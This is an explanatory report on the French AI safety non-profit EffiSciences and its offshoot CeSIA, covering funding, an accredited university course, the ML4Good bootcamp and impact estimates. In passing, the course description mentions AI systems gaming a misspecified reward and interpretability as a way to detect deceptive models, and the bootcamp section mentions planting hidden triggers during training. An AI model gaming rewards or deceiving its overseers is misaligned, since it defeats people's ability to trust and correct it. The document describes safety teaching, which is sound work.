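# EffiSciences and French student AI safety groups, 2022 to 2023

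## How EffiSciences was founded, who paid for it and what it became

EffiSciences is a French non-profit organisation that began work in January 2022. It tries to steer students and researchers toward a few problems its members consider the most serious of the century. Its best-developed programme is in AI safety, the research and policy work intended to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. During 2022 and 2023 its members taught AI safety at some of the most selective schools in France, ran residential bootcamps and hackathons, and by their own count reached about 700 students. Most figures for the period come from the organisation itself, mainly from a review published in June 2023 by three of its members, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet.

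This activity was mostly field-building, which means drawing people into a research field and training them. Very little of it was research. The results of field-building are hard to measure, because a student who takes a course and later works on AI safety might have done so anyway.

In the early 2020s, much of the money for such work came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, describe the movement as a little over 15 years old. Effective altruist organisations typically rank causes by how large the problem is, whether extra effort can make a difference, and how few others are working on it. Many of these organisations started with global poverty and have moved toward the risks of AI.

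### Why a few small schools matter

The écoles normales supérieures (ENS) are four small, selective state schools that train researchers. The one in central Paris is known by its street, rue d'Ulm, and the others are in Lyon, Paris-Saclay and Rennes. Most students in ENS Ulm's own programme, called normaliens, enter by competitive examination after at least two years in the classes préparatoires, intensive courses that follow secondary school. In figures presented to exam candidates, ENS (2026) puts the school's enrolment at about 2,900, including exchange, master's and doctoral students. About 1,550 of these students are normaliens, 910 of whom entered through the examination. ENS de Lyon has 2,400 students and 700 academic staff. France as a whole has close to three million students.

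These schools have far more influence than their size suggests. Most French winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, studied at ENS Ulm, and former students of the schools hold many posts in French laboratories and universities. The MVA (mathematics, vision and learning), a master's programme based at ENS Paris-Saclay, plays a similar role in machine learning. Dana and colleagues call it the most prestigious AI programme in the country and expect many of its students to become leading AI researchers. They were not neutral, since they taught there and Ségerie had been a student on it in 2020–2021. But even if they overstate its importance, a couple of dozen volunteers cannot tour every French university, whereas they can teach at two or three schools and meet a noticeable share of the country's future researchers.

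### Founders, causes and size

The known founders of EffiSciences include Jérémy Andréoletti and Siméon Campos. Andréoletti was a doctoral student in computational biology at ENS Ulm and describes his path as a move from the study of evolution to biosecurity. Campos was later at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk. CeSIA, the Paris centre that grew out of EffiSciences, lists him among its advisers as an EffiSciences co-founder.

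Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, an engineer by training, ran EffiSciences' AI safety unit from 2022 to 2024 and did much of the teaching. Florent Berthet was the organisation's director. Diane Letourneur headed a separate unit for biological risks and taught a seminar at ENS Ulm.

By June 2023 EffiSciences had about 20 volunteers and four employees, and worked on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Most of its documented activity was in AI safety, including the bootcamps and hackathons. The biology unit taught an accredited course and held conferences. There is much less record of its climate work. In a later appeal for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, EffiSciences described its work on AI and biology but did not mention climate.

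### The plan: exposure, upskilling, research, alignment

Dana and colleagues called their plan the ExTRA pipeline, after its four stages. The first is exposure, when a student hears at a talk or a hackathon why some researchers worry about advanced AI. The second is technical upskilling, when the student learns to build and inspect this kind of AI model, for instance at ML4Good, the ten-day bootcamp that EffiSciences created. The third is research, through an internship or a doctoral place. The last is alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Dana and colleagues also placed concrete AI governance measures at this end of the pipeline.

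In 2023 the unit worked almost entirely on the first two stages. It wanted more influence on the third and meant to leave the end of the pipeline to other organisations.

The first of two arguments for the plan was about talent. France, like other European countries, had many gifted students who had never come across the more serious arguments about AI risk, so an hour spent on them should achieve more than an hour spent where everyone had already heard the case. This is the effective altruist criterion of neglectedness, applied to people instead of causes. EffiSciences made a stronger claim to donors, telling them that France had some of the world's best researchers in mathematics and computer science and had no AI safety pipeline at all before EffiSciences created one.

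The other argument was about academic standing. AI ethics, which covers issues such as bias and privacy, already had a recognised place in French universities, and professors could teach it or seek funding for it without surprising anyone. Dana and colleagues thought that the most scientifically solid parts of AI safety could win the same acceptance. Young researchers would then no longer have to choose between AI safety and a university career, so they would give up much less by entering the field. This is why the unit put such effort into the Turing Seminar, its accredited university course.

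Dana and colleagues themselves identified a weakness in the talent argument. They found the existing routes into AI safety "clogged", and many of the students they trained never took the final step into research because they could not find a first internship or programme. If the field lacks positions, finding more gifted students mainly increases the number waiting for one. It may improve the quality of the people who get through, and Dana and colleagues did advise other organisers to concentrate on a very small number of exceptional students. But that is a different and more modest argument than the claim that France is full of untapped talent.

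EffiSciences responded by trying to create its own positions. It put out a call for mentors, seeking researchers to supervise groups of one to three students for an hour or two a week over about three months. By June 2023 it had taken on one research intern, wanted to offer more internships, and was looking into a research laboratory in Paris with a leading university. It later told donors that a lack of openings was one of the most likely reasons the whole effort might fail.

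The unit's plan for governance was unsettled from the start. In the same review, it proposed leaving policy measures to others for the time being and promised more resources for AI governance in the coming year, including training days and outreach to schools of political science. Within a year, it had settled on doing more governance work.

### The grants

The earliest grant on record is $135,000 from the FTX Future Fund, which a grants aggregator lists for April 2022, three months after EffiSciences was founded. The fund quickly gave out money that Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had made with FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It reported 262 grants and investments in 2022, worth about $132 million, so the EffiSciences award was small by its standards. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The aggregator's entry is evidence that the fund awarded the grant, but it doesn't confirm that the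 money was paid.

In January 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, gave EffiSciences $9,600 for programmes that encourage students to do research on existential risks. Its staff described EffiSciences as a "university student group", which may have been accurate that winter, but the organisation had four employees by June. Open Philanthropy made a second grant, of $205,000, in July 2023.

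Lightspeed Grants also contributed. In its Manifund appeal, EffiSciences named Lightspeed and Open Philanthropy as the sources of its most recent funding, without giving an amount. It said its existing money would last until the end of April 2024, nine months after the largest known grant, and asked for enough to continue for up to twelve more months. It hoped to spend some of the money on research posts and internships, on helping groups abroad run their own bootcamps, and on improving relations between people who work on AI safety and those who work on AI ethics.

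The three grants with known amounts total just under $350,000 over two years, which is not much for a national programme with paid staff. One funder supplied about three-fifths of it.

### How close to effective altruism?

EffiSciences was very close to the effective altruism movement in its funding and its people. Taillandier and colleagues count Open Philanthropy, set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former journalist Cari Tuna, among the organisations committed to the movement's principles. The FTX Future Fund was also tied to the movement. Open Philanthropy filed its first grant to EffiSciences under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, which is how a funder might describe field-building. Berthet had co-founded and run EA France, the movement's national organisation, before he became director of EffiSciences, and Andréoletti had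 helped to start the effective altruism group at ENS Ulm.

In public, the organisation presented itself differently. In its call for mentors, it spoke of "a more involved research", meaning research on the pressing problems of the century. Andréoletti has also described a report on mission-driven research, with recommendations for French scientific institutions, and a seminar on the same theme. A group that only wanted recruits for AI safety would have had little reason to write such a report. The founders seem to have sincerely held a view about what scientists should work on that overlaps with effective altruism and that a French academic could accept without having heard of the movement.

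The breadth of causes is weaker evidence of independence. AI and engineered pandemics are the two dangers effective altruists most often rank highest. Climate change sets EffiSciences apart, but it is also the cause on which the organisation has the least to show. Open Philanthropy listed climate among the topics of its first grant, so EffiSciences was not hiding that work from funders. It was not hiding effective altruism from everyone else either, since Berthet's past appears in the Manifund appeal and Andréoletti's in his own profile on a forum for effective altruists. However, such a history is a credential in both places, and a student who turned up for a hackathon may well have seen neither.

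Taillandier and colleagues argue that effective altruists not only pay for research but also dispute who counts as an expert and try to reshape whole fields. In one of their examples, global health specialists use the label "neglected tropical diseases" for illnesses that donors had overlooked in favour of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, put all of these diseases into one calculation, reasoning that the three better-known diseases were underfunded too. By choosing the measure, Dalton, an outsider to the field, changed a category that the specialists had fought for.

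The French case partly fits this account. EffiSciences tried to move the boundary of an expert community by using foundation money from abroad to establish AI safety in universities where AI ethics already covered related questions, and it hoped that established researchers would shift their agendas toward safety. But its method was unusually deferential. Taillandier and colleagues describe effective altruism as a movement ready to set its own rankings above those of established experts, and one of their interviewees remarked that in it "everybody is self-taught". EffiSciences sought the approval of the experts' own institutions through course credits, examinations and rooms at ENS Ulm, which any department could have refused.

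The comparison is also limited because the interviews on AI safety took place in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London, where the movement had far more money and people than it ever had in Paris. A few hundred thousand dollars was not enough to create a discipline, but it could determine which version of AI safety French students met first, since almost nobody else in France was teaching it.

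When asked on Manifund how the project might fail, EffiSciences answered that AI safety, or the organisation itself, could get a bad name in France, which would keep talented people away. Its remedy was to talk to people on different sides of the debate about AI.

### CeSIA and the turn to policy

In the spring of 2024 EffiSciences set up the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an AI safety centre in Paris. CeSIA's own accounts give both March and May as the date. Ségerie became executive director, and Berthet was to run operations. Alexandre Variengien, who had worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, took charge of research. Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, became part-time scientific director, which gave the centre a link to an established university.

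In its appeal on Manifund, CeSIA budgeted $338,000 for twelve months, nearly as much as all the EffiSciences grants with known amounts combined. This included $212,000 for salaries, $74,000 for programmes and $52,000 for general expenses. It had already raised $150,000. CeSIA still planned to do field-building, but its main mission was now to shape public and policy discussion of AI safety. It also planned to do technical work with organisations responsible for applying the European Union's AI Act.

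Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, commented under the appeal that advocacy, technical research and field-building seemed to him very different things for a small new organisation to attempt at once. He asked why CeSIA had chosen to do all three and how worried it was about "being spread too thin".

Berthet conceded that CeSIA might have to narrow its work, but replied that trying several approaches would show which ones to drop. He also argued that the parts supported one another. Field-building had been running for two years, took a predictable amount of staff time and had brought in volunteers, and CeSIA had more than 15 of them. The technical work consisted of a single project, BELLS, a benchmark that tests the filters placed around a language model rather than the model itself. The project needed few people and gave CeSIA something to offer the public bodies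 it wanted to influence.

This is a reasonable answer for two of the three activities, but a weak one for advocacy, which was the centre's declared main mission and had the fewest people and the shortest record. According to Berthet, CeSIA had not yet begun policy advocacy proper and was still recruiting someone to lead it, while public awareness work had about half a staff post and three or four volunteers.

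CeSIA's work stayed broad at first. When it introduced itself to international readers before the AI summit that France hosted in February 2025, it had eight employees and three freelancers and described four lines of work. It was contributing to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a video by one of the French YouTubers it had advised had passed three million views, so the neglected side of the plan had caught up quickly. The bootcamp was moving to a new organisation with its own director. CeSIA's funders included Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both well known in effective altruist and AI safety giving. Some of the bootcamps had also received money from Erasmus+, a European Commission programme, a kind of support that EffiSciences had not had in its first two years.

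By 2026 the work centred mainly on policy. In his curriculum vitae, Ségerie (2026) reports leading a team of seven that works on French AI policy, the application of the EU's AI Act, and an international campaign for "red lines", limits that no AI developer or government should cross. CeSIA started and coordinated the campaign's public appeal, which 12 Nobel laureates signed and the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa presented at the United Nations General Assembly. Ségerie still teaches the university course, and he also lists a role through 2028 as an official evaluator for the EU's AI Office, in a consortium that studies how AI systems could manipulate people.

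In spring 2026, CeSIA, an offshoot of EffiSciences, published a hiring notice titled *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment*. Its goal was to build, within 18 months, the institutional capacity to replace AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones. It was hiring three people, for policy analysis, communications and operations, and none of the posts was in teaching. According to the notice, 8% of French respondents to an OpinionWay poll commissioned by CeSIA wanted to speed up AI development, and 42% wanted to pause it or slow it significantly. During France's presidency of the G7, the Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA have been consulting governments and foundations on how they fund research into AI safety and cybersecurity, to help map where the field's money goes.

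This is still a wide range of work for an organisation of seven people, and Nanda's question remains relevant. But the work is less varied than it was in 2024, because nearly all of it now serves policy.

EffiSciences, the parent organisation, was for a time CeSIA's legal home, and Berthet directed would-be donors to it until the centre could register as a separate non-profit. Under its own name, EffiSciences moved toward biology. Manifund's *Biosecurity bootcamp by EffiSciences* describes a five-day course for people who want careers in reducing biological risks, taught mainly by two post-doctoral researchers in virology and vaccinology. It is unclear how active EffiSciences remains in 2026. Andréoletti, the biologist among its founders, has instead moved into AI and is now head of research at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, another French organisation.

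## The Turing Seminar: an accredited AI safety course

EffiSciences created the Turing Seminar so that students could learn about AI safety as part of a degree. By June 2023 its members had taught three courses, one in the MVA master's programme, one at ENS Paris-Saclay and one at ENS Ulm. The mathematics department of ENS Paris-Saclay runs the MVA, so the three courses belonged to two schools, although Dana and colleagues described them as courses in France's top three universities.

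### What accreditation means

A French master's degree is a national diploma. It takes 120 credits beyond the bachelor's level, according to the examination rules of Université de Toulon, under a European system (ECTS) that lets universities recognise one another's courses. The ministry accredits degree programmes, and Université Paris Cité (2025), one of the MVA's partners, notes in *Intelligence artificielle pour la cybersecurite* that this accreditation comes up every five years. The seminar was therefore accredited only in the sense that a programme the state already recognised had agreed to count it toward its degree. The ministry did not have to judge AI safety as a subject.

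The MVA is the second year of a master's and carries 60 credits, according to Institut Polytechnique de Paris's *Master Year 2 Mathematics, Vision, Learning*. Université Paris-Saclay's November 2021 brochure, *Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage*, lists 48 courses, none of them about AI safety. Students had to pass eight and complete a research internship. In the university's current course list, *M2 Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage*, most courses carry 5 credits, the internship carries 20, and the Turing Seminar carries 2.5, which is half as much as most courses and about 4% of the year's total.

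The MVA programme offers many courses, so asking it to add a small elective is a modest request. Ségerie, the main teacher, was a former MVA student, which surely helped. Dana and colleagues advised other groups that if they had someone able to teach, it could be worth sending a couple of emails to ask about running a course. EffiSciences also worked with researchers who already taught courses, and proposed a final exam on AI safety for their students. On his website, Ségerie says he assessed groups' AI safety projects in Responsible Machine Learning, an MVA course on topics such as fairness and accountability.

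### Was it the first?

The people behind the seminar have grown more confident in describing it as the first of its kind. In June 2023 Dana and colleagues wrote that nobody else had taught academic courses on these topics in France. CeSIA later called its courses at ENS Ulm and in the MVA the "only and first" accredited ones in the country, and suggested, with a question mark, that the same might be true of the European Union. *Are We Losing Control?*, ai-phi's February 2026 announcement of a talk by Ségerie, describes the ENS course, without a question mark, as the first university-accredited one in the EU on the safety of general-purpose AI.

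The French claim is plausible if "AI safety" means the dangers of very capable general systems. Under a broader definition, Responsible Machine Learning came first, since it appears in the 2021 brochure.

The EU claim is harder to check. The University of Tartu in Estonia taught much the same material in its *Special Course in Machine Learning*, but held its first seminar in September 2023, after EffiSciences had finished three courses. In Germany, the University of Tübingen offers a 6-credit module called *AI Safety*, and RWTH Aachen scheduled a *Safety in AI Seminar* for the winter of 2025/26. None of these courses contradicts the claim, but it comes from the course's organisers and a speaker's biography, neither of which cites a survey of European universities. The claim is probably true of France but remains unproven for the EU.

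### The teacher and the syllabus

Before he turned to AI safety full-time, Ségerie did research on Inria's Parietal team and at Neurospin, both of which work on brain imaging. He also spent a year as chief technology officer of a five-person start-up that tried to build a search engine for academic papers. He was a teaching assistant at MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp in Berkeley, and has taught at ARENA, a similar programme in London. Jeanne Salle, who organised a weekly reading group on AI safety, also taught the seminar at ENS Ulm.

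EffiSciences adapted the course from the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, a public reading list that Richard Ngo compiled for people with many different backgrounds to read alone or discuss in a group. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks.) The EffiSciences version had ten two-hour sessions of lectures, workshops and exercises, with about 1,001 slides by Ségerie.

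The course began with what the best AI systems could do at the time, then presented a threat model, an account of how such systems might cause serious harm. Later sessions covered technical problems. One was reward misspecification, where developers train a system to maximise a measure that differs from what they want, and the system scores well without doing the intended job. Another was goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but makes it behave in unintended ways in new situations. Students also learned about scalable oversight, the problem of checking AI work that is too long or difficult for a person to judge directly.

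The course ended with interpretability, first in vision models and then in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

### A session on vision models

Developers train a neural network instead of writing its rules by hand. Training sets millions or billions of numerical weights, and the resulting network may work very well without anyone knowing how. Interpretability is the attempt to find out how it works. Krishna and Kamath (2026), in a University of Washington lecture called *Interpretability*, give three reasons to want to know what a model relies on. People can trust the model more if it relies on the right thing, design a better one if it relies on the wrong thing, and learn from it if it relies on something nobody had noticed.

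Mechanistic interpretability is a more ambitious version that tries to reverse-engineer a network from its parts, as Grey, Ségerie and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Safety Atlas*, the textbook that grew out of the seminar. They hope such methods could help detect deceptive behaviour, which testing the model's answers alone might miss.

Ségerie and Salle shared a draft chapter on the vision material from the ENS Ulm course, *AI Safety 101*. It introduces nine papers that together cover several ways of looking inside an image classifier.

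Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, shows which part of a picture supports a model's answer. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog". The network's later layers produce many feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where a pattern appears in the picture. For each map, Grad-CAM calculates how much the "dog" score would rise if each value rose slightly, and averages the results to get a weight. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together, sets negative values to zero and lays the result over the photograph as a heat map. If the heat map highlights the grass instead of the dog, the model has probably learned to associate grass with the label.

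Feature visualisation is a method for finding out what a single neuron responds to. Olah and colleagues (2017) start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to make the chosen neuron more active, until a pattern such as fur or a wheel emerges. A person still has to interpret the resulting image.

Network Dissection, by Bau and colleagues (2017), replaces that judgement with a score. The researchers take images in which people have labelled the pixels by concept, and mark the regions where a neuron is most active. They divide the area where the neuron's region and the label overlap by the total area the two cover. For example, if the neuron's region has 100 pixels, the labelled dog has 200, and 60 pixels belong to both, the score is 60/240, or 0.25. A neuron that scores above a fixed threshold for "dog" counts as a dog detector. Two later papers in the chapter extend the method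 from single concepts to logical combinations of concepts and descriptions in ordinary language.

The chapter also covers circuits, the connections through which simple features build complex ones. In an example from Olah and colleagues (2020), a car detector uses earlier detectors for windows and wheels. Its weights favour windows in the upper part of the image and wheels in the lower part. This is much closer to an explanation than a heat map, because it describes how the network reaches its answer. But the same paper describes neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and these are much harder to explain.

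One paper the chapter mentions briefly is a warning about the whole approach. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced nearly the same heat maps. Those maps looked convincing but could not have shown what the model had learned.

Dana and colleagues thought it very important to keep an academic course interactive. They recommended exercises at the end of each part of a lesson and, in some sessions, ten-minute discussions among the participants.

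### Few recruits, better standing

Forty students had taken the seminar by June 2023. Five were looking for further training in AI safety, and two were going to teach the course the following year. Dana and colleagues concluded that the seminar had not been an efficient way to draw people into AI safety, partly because of the shortage of internships. The format probably contributed too, since students take an elective because they need credits, and many will already have other plans.

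They valued the seminar more for improving their standing with the universities, and expected it to make further collaboration easier. The course continued, and CeSIA later worked with ENS Paris-Saclay on a free online course, both of which support that expectation.

Their boldest claim was that the seminar "proves" that topics such as mechanistic interpretability are scientifically mature enough to teach. Other universities also teach such topics. Examples include the Washington lecture and Bau Lab's *The Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks*, a class handbook on mechanistic interpretability. The MVA now lists a course on explainable AI that carries twice as many credits as the Turing Seminar.

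Much of the vision material, including Grad-CAM and Network Dissection, came from mainstream computer vision, so a department could teach it without taking a position on whether AI might cause a catastrophe. The threat models were harder for a department to accept, but the schools gave credit for a course that included them.

A subject can also be ready to teach before its methods are reliable. *Principled Interpretability in Vision Models*, a tutorial at the leading computer vision conference CVPR, describes interpretability as fragmented and without standardised evaluation. Grey and colleagues acknowledge "significant limitations" in current techniques. Ségerie, the seminar's main teacher, went further in his 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He criticised most of the proposed ways that interpretability, one of the seminar's main subjects, might reduce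 the risks of AI. These doubts are no reason to leave it out of a master's programme, but they mean the seminar showed only that there was enough published work to teach and examine.

### The one-day version

EffiSciences also condensed the seminar into a less technical training day of talks and exercises. The talks covered why AI safety might be an important problem, with examples of technical difficulties and possible solutions. By June 2023 EffiSciences had run the day three times, for 45 students in total, and had put the talks on YouTube in French.

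Food for a training day cost about €100, or roughly €7 per student at average attendance. This excludes the time needed to prepare the talks and workshops, although much of the material must already have been prepared for the seminar.

Dana and colleagues were optimistic about the format and planned to repeat it regularly. They also considered it a good filter for ML4Good, because a day of dense talks lets students find out whether the subject interests them and lets organisers meet possible applicants before offering anyone a place on a ten-day course. Dana and colleagues did not report how many of the 45 went on to the bootcamp, so it is hard to know how well the filter worked.

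### The textbook and the course today

The original curriculum relied on a long list of papers and blog posts, many of which assumed knowledge that beginners did not have. Different authors also used different names for closely related ideas. Markov Grey, who had been in five reading groups based on the curriculum, found that about half the participants tended to drop out by the fourth week. By the end, often only two or three of ten or twelve participants still came regularly.

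Grey, Ségerie and Salle set out to replace the links with one continuous text. They had worked on it for seven or eight months without funding when they asked for money on Manifund. They reported there that 90% of ML4Good participants preferred their draft to the materials of BlueDot, which runs the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Ségerie had designed the bootcamp those participants were attending, so they were not fully neutral.

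The *AI Safety Atlas* now has nine chapters. Like the seminar, it starts with capabilities and risks and ends with interpretability. It also has full chapters on governance and on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. *AI Safety Atlas* on Manifund, a 2025 appeal, reported that more than 400 students had used the text in six months. Readers gave the newer chapters an average of 4.2 out of 5 and the older ones 3.7. CeSIA's *Impact* has since put the number of students it has reached directly at over 1,000.

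According to the same appeal, the courses at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay were teaching about 100 students a year from the book, compared with 40 in total by June 2023. Université Paris-Saclay's *M2 Mathematics, Vision, Learning* lists 180 places for the MVA. If most of the 100 came from that programme, about half of its students were taking the seminar.

The course has become shorter as it has grown. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* describes a later run of seven two-hour sessions and a project. The MVA's 2026–27 list includes the seminar in the first semester, with 12 hours of lectures in French. The name has also changed. Ségerie's website describes the course as an introduction to AGI safety, while the official title refers to the safety and interpretability of "general-purpose AI", the term used in European law.

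## The ML4Good bootcamp

ML4Good was a free residential bootcamp that EffiSciences ran for about 20 people at a time. It had better results than the Turing Seminar, which taught 40 students and recruited few of them. Dana and colleagues thought ML4Good was their best programme.

EffiSciences announced the first camp in June 2022, five months after starting work. The camp was for French speakers and had no place or date yet, because the organisers first wanted to know when participants were free. By June 2023 there had been two camps in France, with 36 participants in all. Each camp had two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees, and was usually held in a rented house in the countryside.

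EffiSciences' *ML for Good*, an invitation to one of the early camps, asked for strong motivation, a little coding experience, at least a year of higher education that included mathematics, and a wish to improve the world. It told anyone unsure about their coding to apply anyway. The camp was free, and the organisers could also pay for travel.

### Ten days in a rented house

The programme in the invitation starts with an arrival day and a barbecue, followed by nine days of work. On the first morning, trainees learned the basics of PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. By the afternoon they were writing a ResNet, a kind of image classifier, from scratch.

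On the second day they wrote the algorithms that train such a network. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. For each weight, the computer calculates a gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. In stochastic gradient descent, the simplest of these algorithms, the computer does this for a small batch of examples and then updates every weight:

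new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. With a weight of 0.50, a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. Many thousands of such steps turn random weights into a working classifier. Trainees also coded Adam, a refinement that adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. In the afternoon they learned to make a network fail, either by changing a picture slightly so that the model misreads it or by planting hidden triggers during training.

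On the third day, trainees wrote their own implementation of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, or more exactly the next word fragment. Its main mechanism is attention. For each position in the text, the model scores how relevant every earlier position is, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the information from those positions in these proportions. Trainees spent the next day experimenting on language models and trying interpretability methods.

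On the fifth day the trainees moved on to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. They coded a basic policy gradient algorithm, which makes an action more likely if it led to a high reward, and then had the afternoon off. On the sixth day they returned to interpretability. One exercise was the logit lens, which sends the values from a language model's middle layer straight to the output step to show which word the model would have predicted at that point. In another, called probing, they fitted a small classifier to the model's internal values to test whether those values contained a particular piece of information.

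The last three days covered the AI safety literature, a discussion of competing research agendas, and a project of about a day and a half. The evenings included summaries of the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and talks by machine learning researchers.

The invitation promised an extremely solid grounding for whatever deep learning research participants might choose. That was surely too much for roughly 40 hours of coding, spread over six technical days of about seven hours each, with one afternoon free. Dana and colleagues later described the aim more modestly, as giving people enough background to start a research project, a hackathon or an internship.

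### A shorter version of MLAB

The camp followed the model of the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* offered three weeks of teaching in January 2022, with all expenses paid. The organisers expected to invite about 20 people, and 28 took part.

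Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* describes what those 28 did. They programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, which is at least 120 hours over three weeks, three times as much as at ML4Good. Like the French trainees, they built a ResNet and GPT-2. They also wrote a simple clone of parts of PyTorch, split the training of large models across several processors, and applied reinforcement learning to language models. An optional fourth week was for projects. MLAB was meant for people who were already strong programmers.

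ML4Good cut much of this engineering and gave more time to AI safety. Some MLAB participants had been surprised by how little the main curriculum covered alignment. Buck Shlegeris, who designed that curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, thought alignment research on machine learning systems needed basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people could learn the skills first and apply them to alignment later.

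Dana and colleagues kept the camp short for a different reason. In their experience, getting people started mattered at least as much as teaching them technical skills, and students most needed to realise that meaningful work was possible within two years. They preferred to continue the training afterwards through study groups and hackathons.

This makes sense for students who have never considered the field, but much of the camp's value then depends on what they do afterwards. MLAB had an advantage here because Redwood, which ran it, was also hiring, while EffiSciences had almost no research posts to offer. Redwood took on three participants and three teaching assistants from MLAB's first round, although about two-thirds of the participants were students who could not start work immediately.

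Dana and colleagues also called their camp "way cheaper" than Redwood's, at about €900 per participant. This is easy to believe, since Redwood paid for travel to California, three weeks of housing and food, and salaries for teaching assistants, though its announcements don't give a cost per participant.

### What 16 out of 36 means

EffiSciences counted 16 of the 36 people who attended the two French camps (44%) as highly involved in AI safety by June 2023. The label covered anyone who was convinced of the problem and was working on it through activities such as internships, policy work, further study, writing blog posts or helping to teach AI safety courses, so many of the 16 may not have had a job in the field.

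EffiSciences also used a stricter measure, the counterfactual full-time equivalent. This was its estimate of how much full-time work on AI safety people would do in the coming months because of EffiSciences. If the organisers expected a trainee to spend half her working time on AI safety, but only a tenth without the camp, she would add 0.4 to the total. The total for the two camps was 7.4, or 3.7 per camp and a little under 0.5 per highly involved person.

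This figure is a forecast that adds up part-time commitments and includes study. Dana and colleagues were therefore too generous when they interpreted it as 3.7 new full-time people starting work after each camp.

At €900 each, 36 places cost €32,400, or €2,025 per highly involved person and about €4,400 per full-time equivalent. That is remarkably cheap if the estimates are right, but the €900 can hardly include much staff time. Carolina Oliveira, one of ML4Good's two full-time employees in 2025, told the interviewer Gergő Gaspar that a camp cost about €30,000 on average, with staff as the largest expense. She thought the earlier camps had probably cost more. At €900 a head, a French camp for 18 people cost €16,200, so volunteers or salaries outside the camp's budget must have covered much of the work. Even at €1,500 a place, the later average for a camp of 20 people, the same results would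 have cost about €7,300 per full-time equivalent, which is still cheap.

The estimates are a bigger problem. The people who ran the camps decided who was highly involved and guessed what each person would otherwise have done. They had reason to want the programme to succeed and were raising money when they published the results. They also had no comparison group. Applicants had to be very motivated and willing to give up more than a week to study AI safety, and some would have entered the field without the camp. If half of the 16 would have done so, the cost per additional person doubles to €4,050. The counterfactual measure is meant to correct for this, but it depends on the organisers' guesses.

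Sixteen of 36 is still a high share, and even half of it would exceed the seminar's recruitment rate. It is good evidence that many participants stayed interested, but much weaker evidence that the camp was the cause.

### The unit's total of 23 full-time equivalents

Across all its activities, the AI safety unit counted 43 highly involved people, whose work added up to 23 full-time equivalents. The two camps supplied about a third of that work. The total also includes the unit's founders and volunteers. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet explain in a footnote that creating the unit enabled its founders to work on AI safety, and that they counted only the work the founders would not have done otherwise.

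Including the founders in the total is defensible, because their work was real and a donor might reasonably want to count it, but it is no evidence that the teaching worked. A field-building group that counts its own organisers will show some impact before it has taught anyone. The better figure for students alone is the 30 whom the same review describes as already turning their careers toward AI safety research or field-building. The total leaves out the camps that EffiSciences helped to start abroad, so in that respect it is too low.

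*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 400 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety worldwide in 2022, 300 of them in technical research. EffiSciences' figure of 23 for one year in France isn't directly comparable, because it included people who were still learning, while the worldwide estimate covers work at established organisations.

### After the camp

Trainees finished a camp with a small project, and many wanted to continue. EffiSciences put some of them into self-study groups, which did not go well, and looked for outside researchers to supervise others. In its published call for mentors, EffiSciences asked for only about 13 to 26 hours in total from each. The projects could be technical or conceptual, and EffiSciences encouraged researchers to apply even if they doubted their skills or availability. In return, it offered them a "significant chance" of creating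 a new AI safety researcher.

That was optimistic, because although a mentor can help a student finish a first piece of work to support an application, someone still has to offer the post. EffiSciences had been relying on places such as SERI MATS to provide posts. SERI MATS is a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. Dana and colleagues concluded that this was not enough. The review does not give the number of mentors who came forward.

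The early invitation told applicants that meeting experts at the camp would create internship opportunities. For many trainees, those internships did not exist, at least in France. The shortage also affects how to interpret the results, because a trainee who kept studying while looking for a first position could still count as highly involved.

### Copies abroad and later growth

Participants in the first French camp later formed the Lausanne AI Alignment group in Switzerland, which ran its own ML4Good in February 2023 and planned another for September. EffiSciences offered organisers abroad its teachers, programme, coding notebooks and advice on logistics. It was also helping Yannick Mühlhäuser, Evander Hammer and Nia Gardner prepare a German camp for 24 August to 3 September 2023. ML4Good's *Apply to ML4G Germany* describes a programme much like the French one, with seven days of deep learning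 and three of safety literature and projects.

The French camps were becoming international too. EffiSciences advertised in English for its next session, scheduled for 31 July to 9 August 2023 at a site 40 minutes from Paris. Dana and colleagues were impressed by the foreign applicants and hoped to help start camps in countries such as Italy and India.

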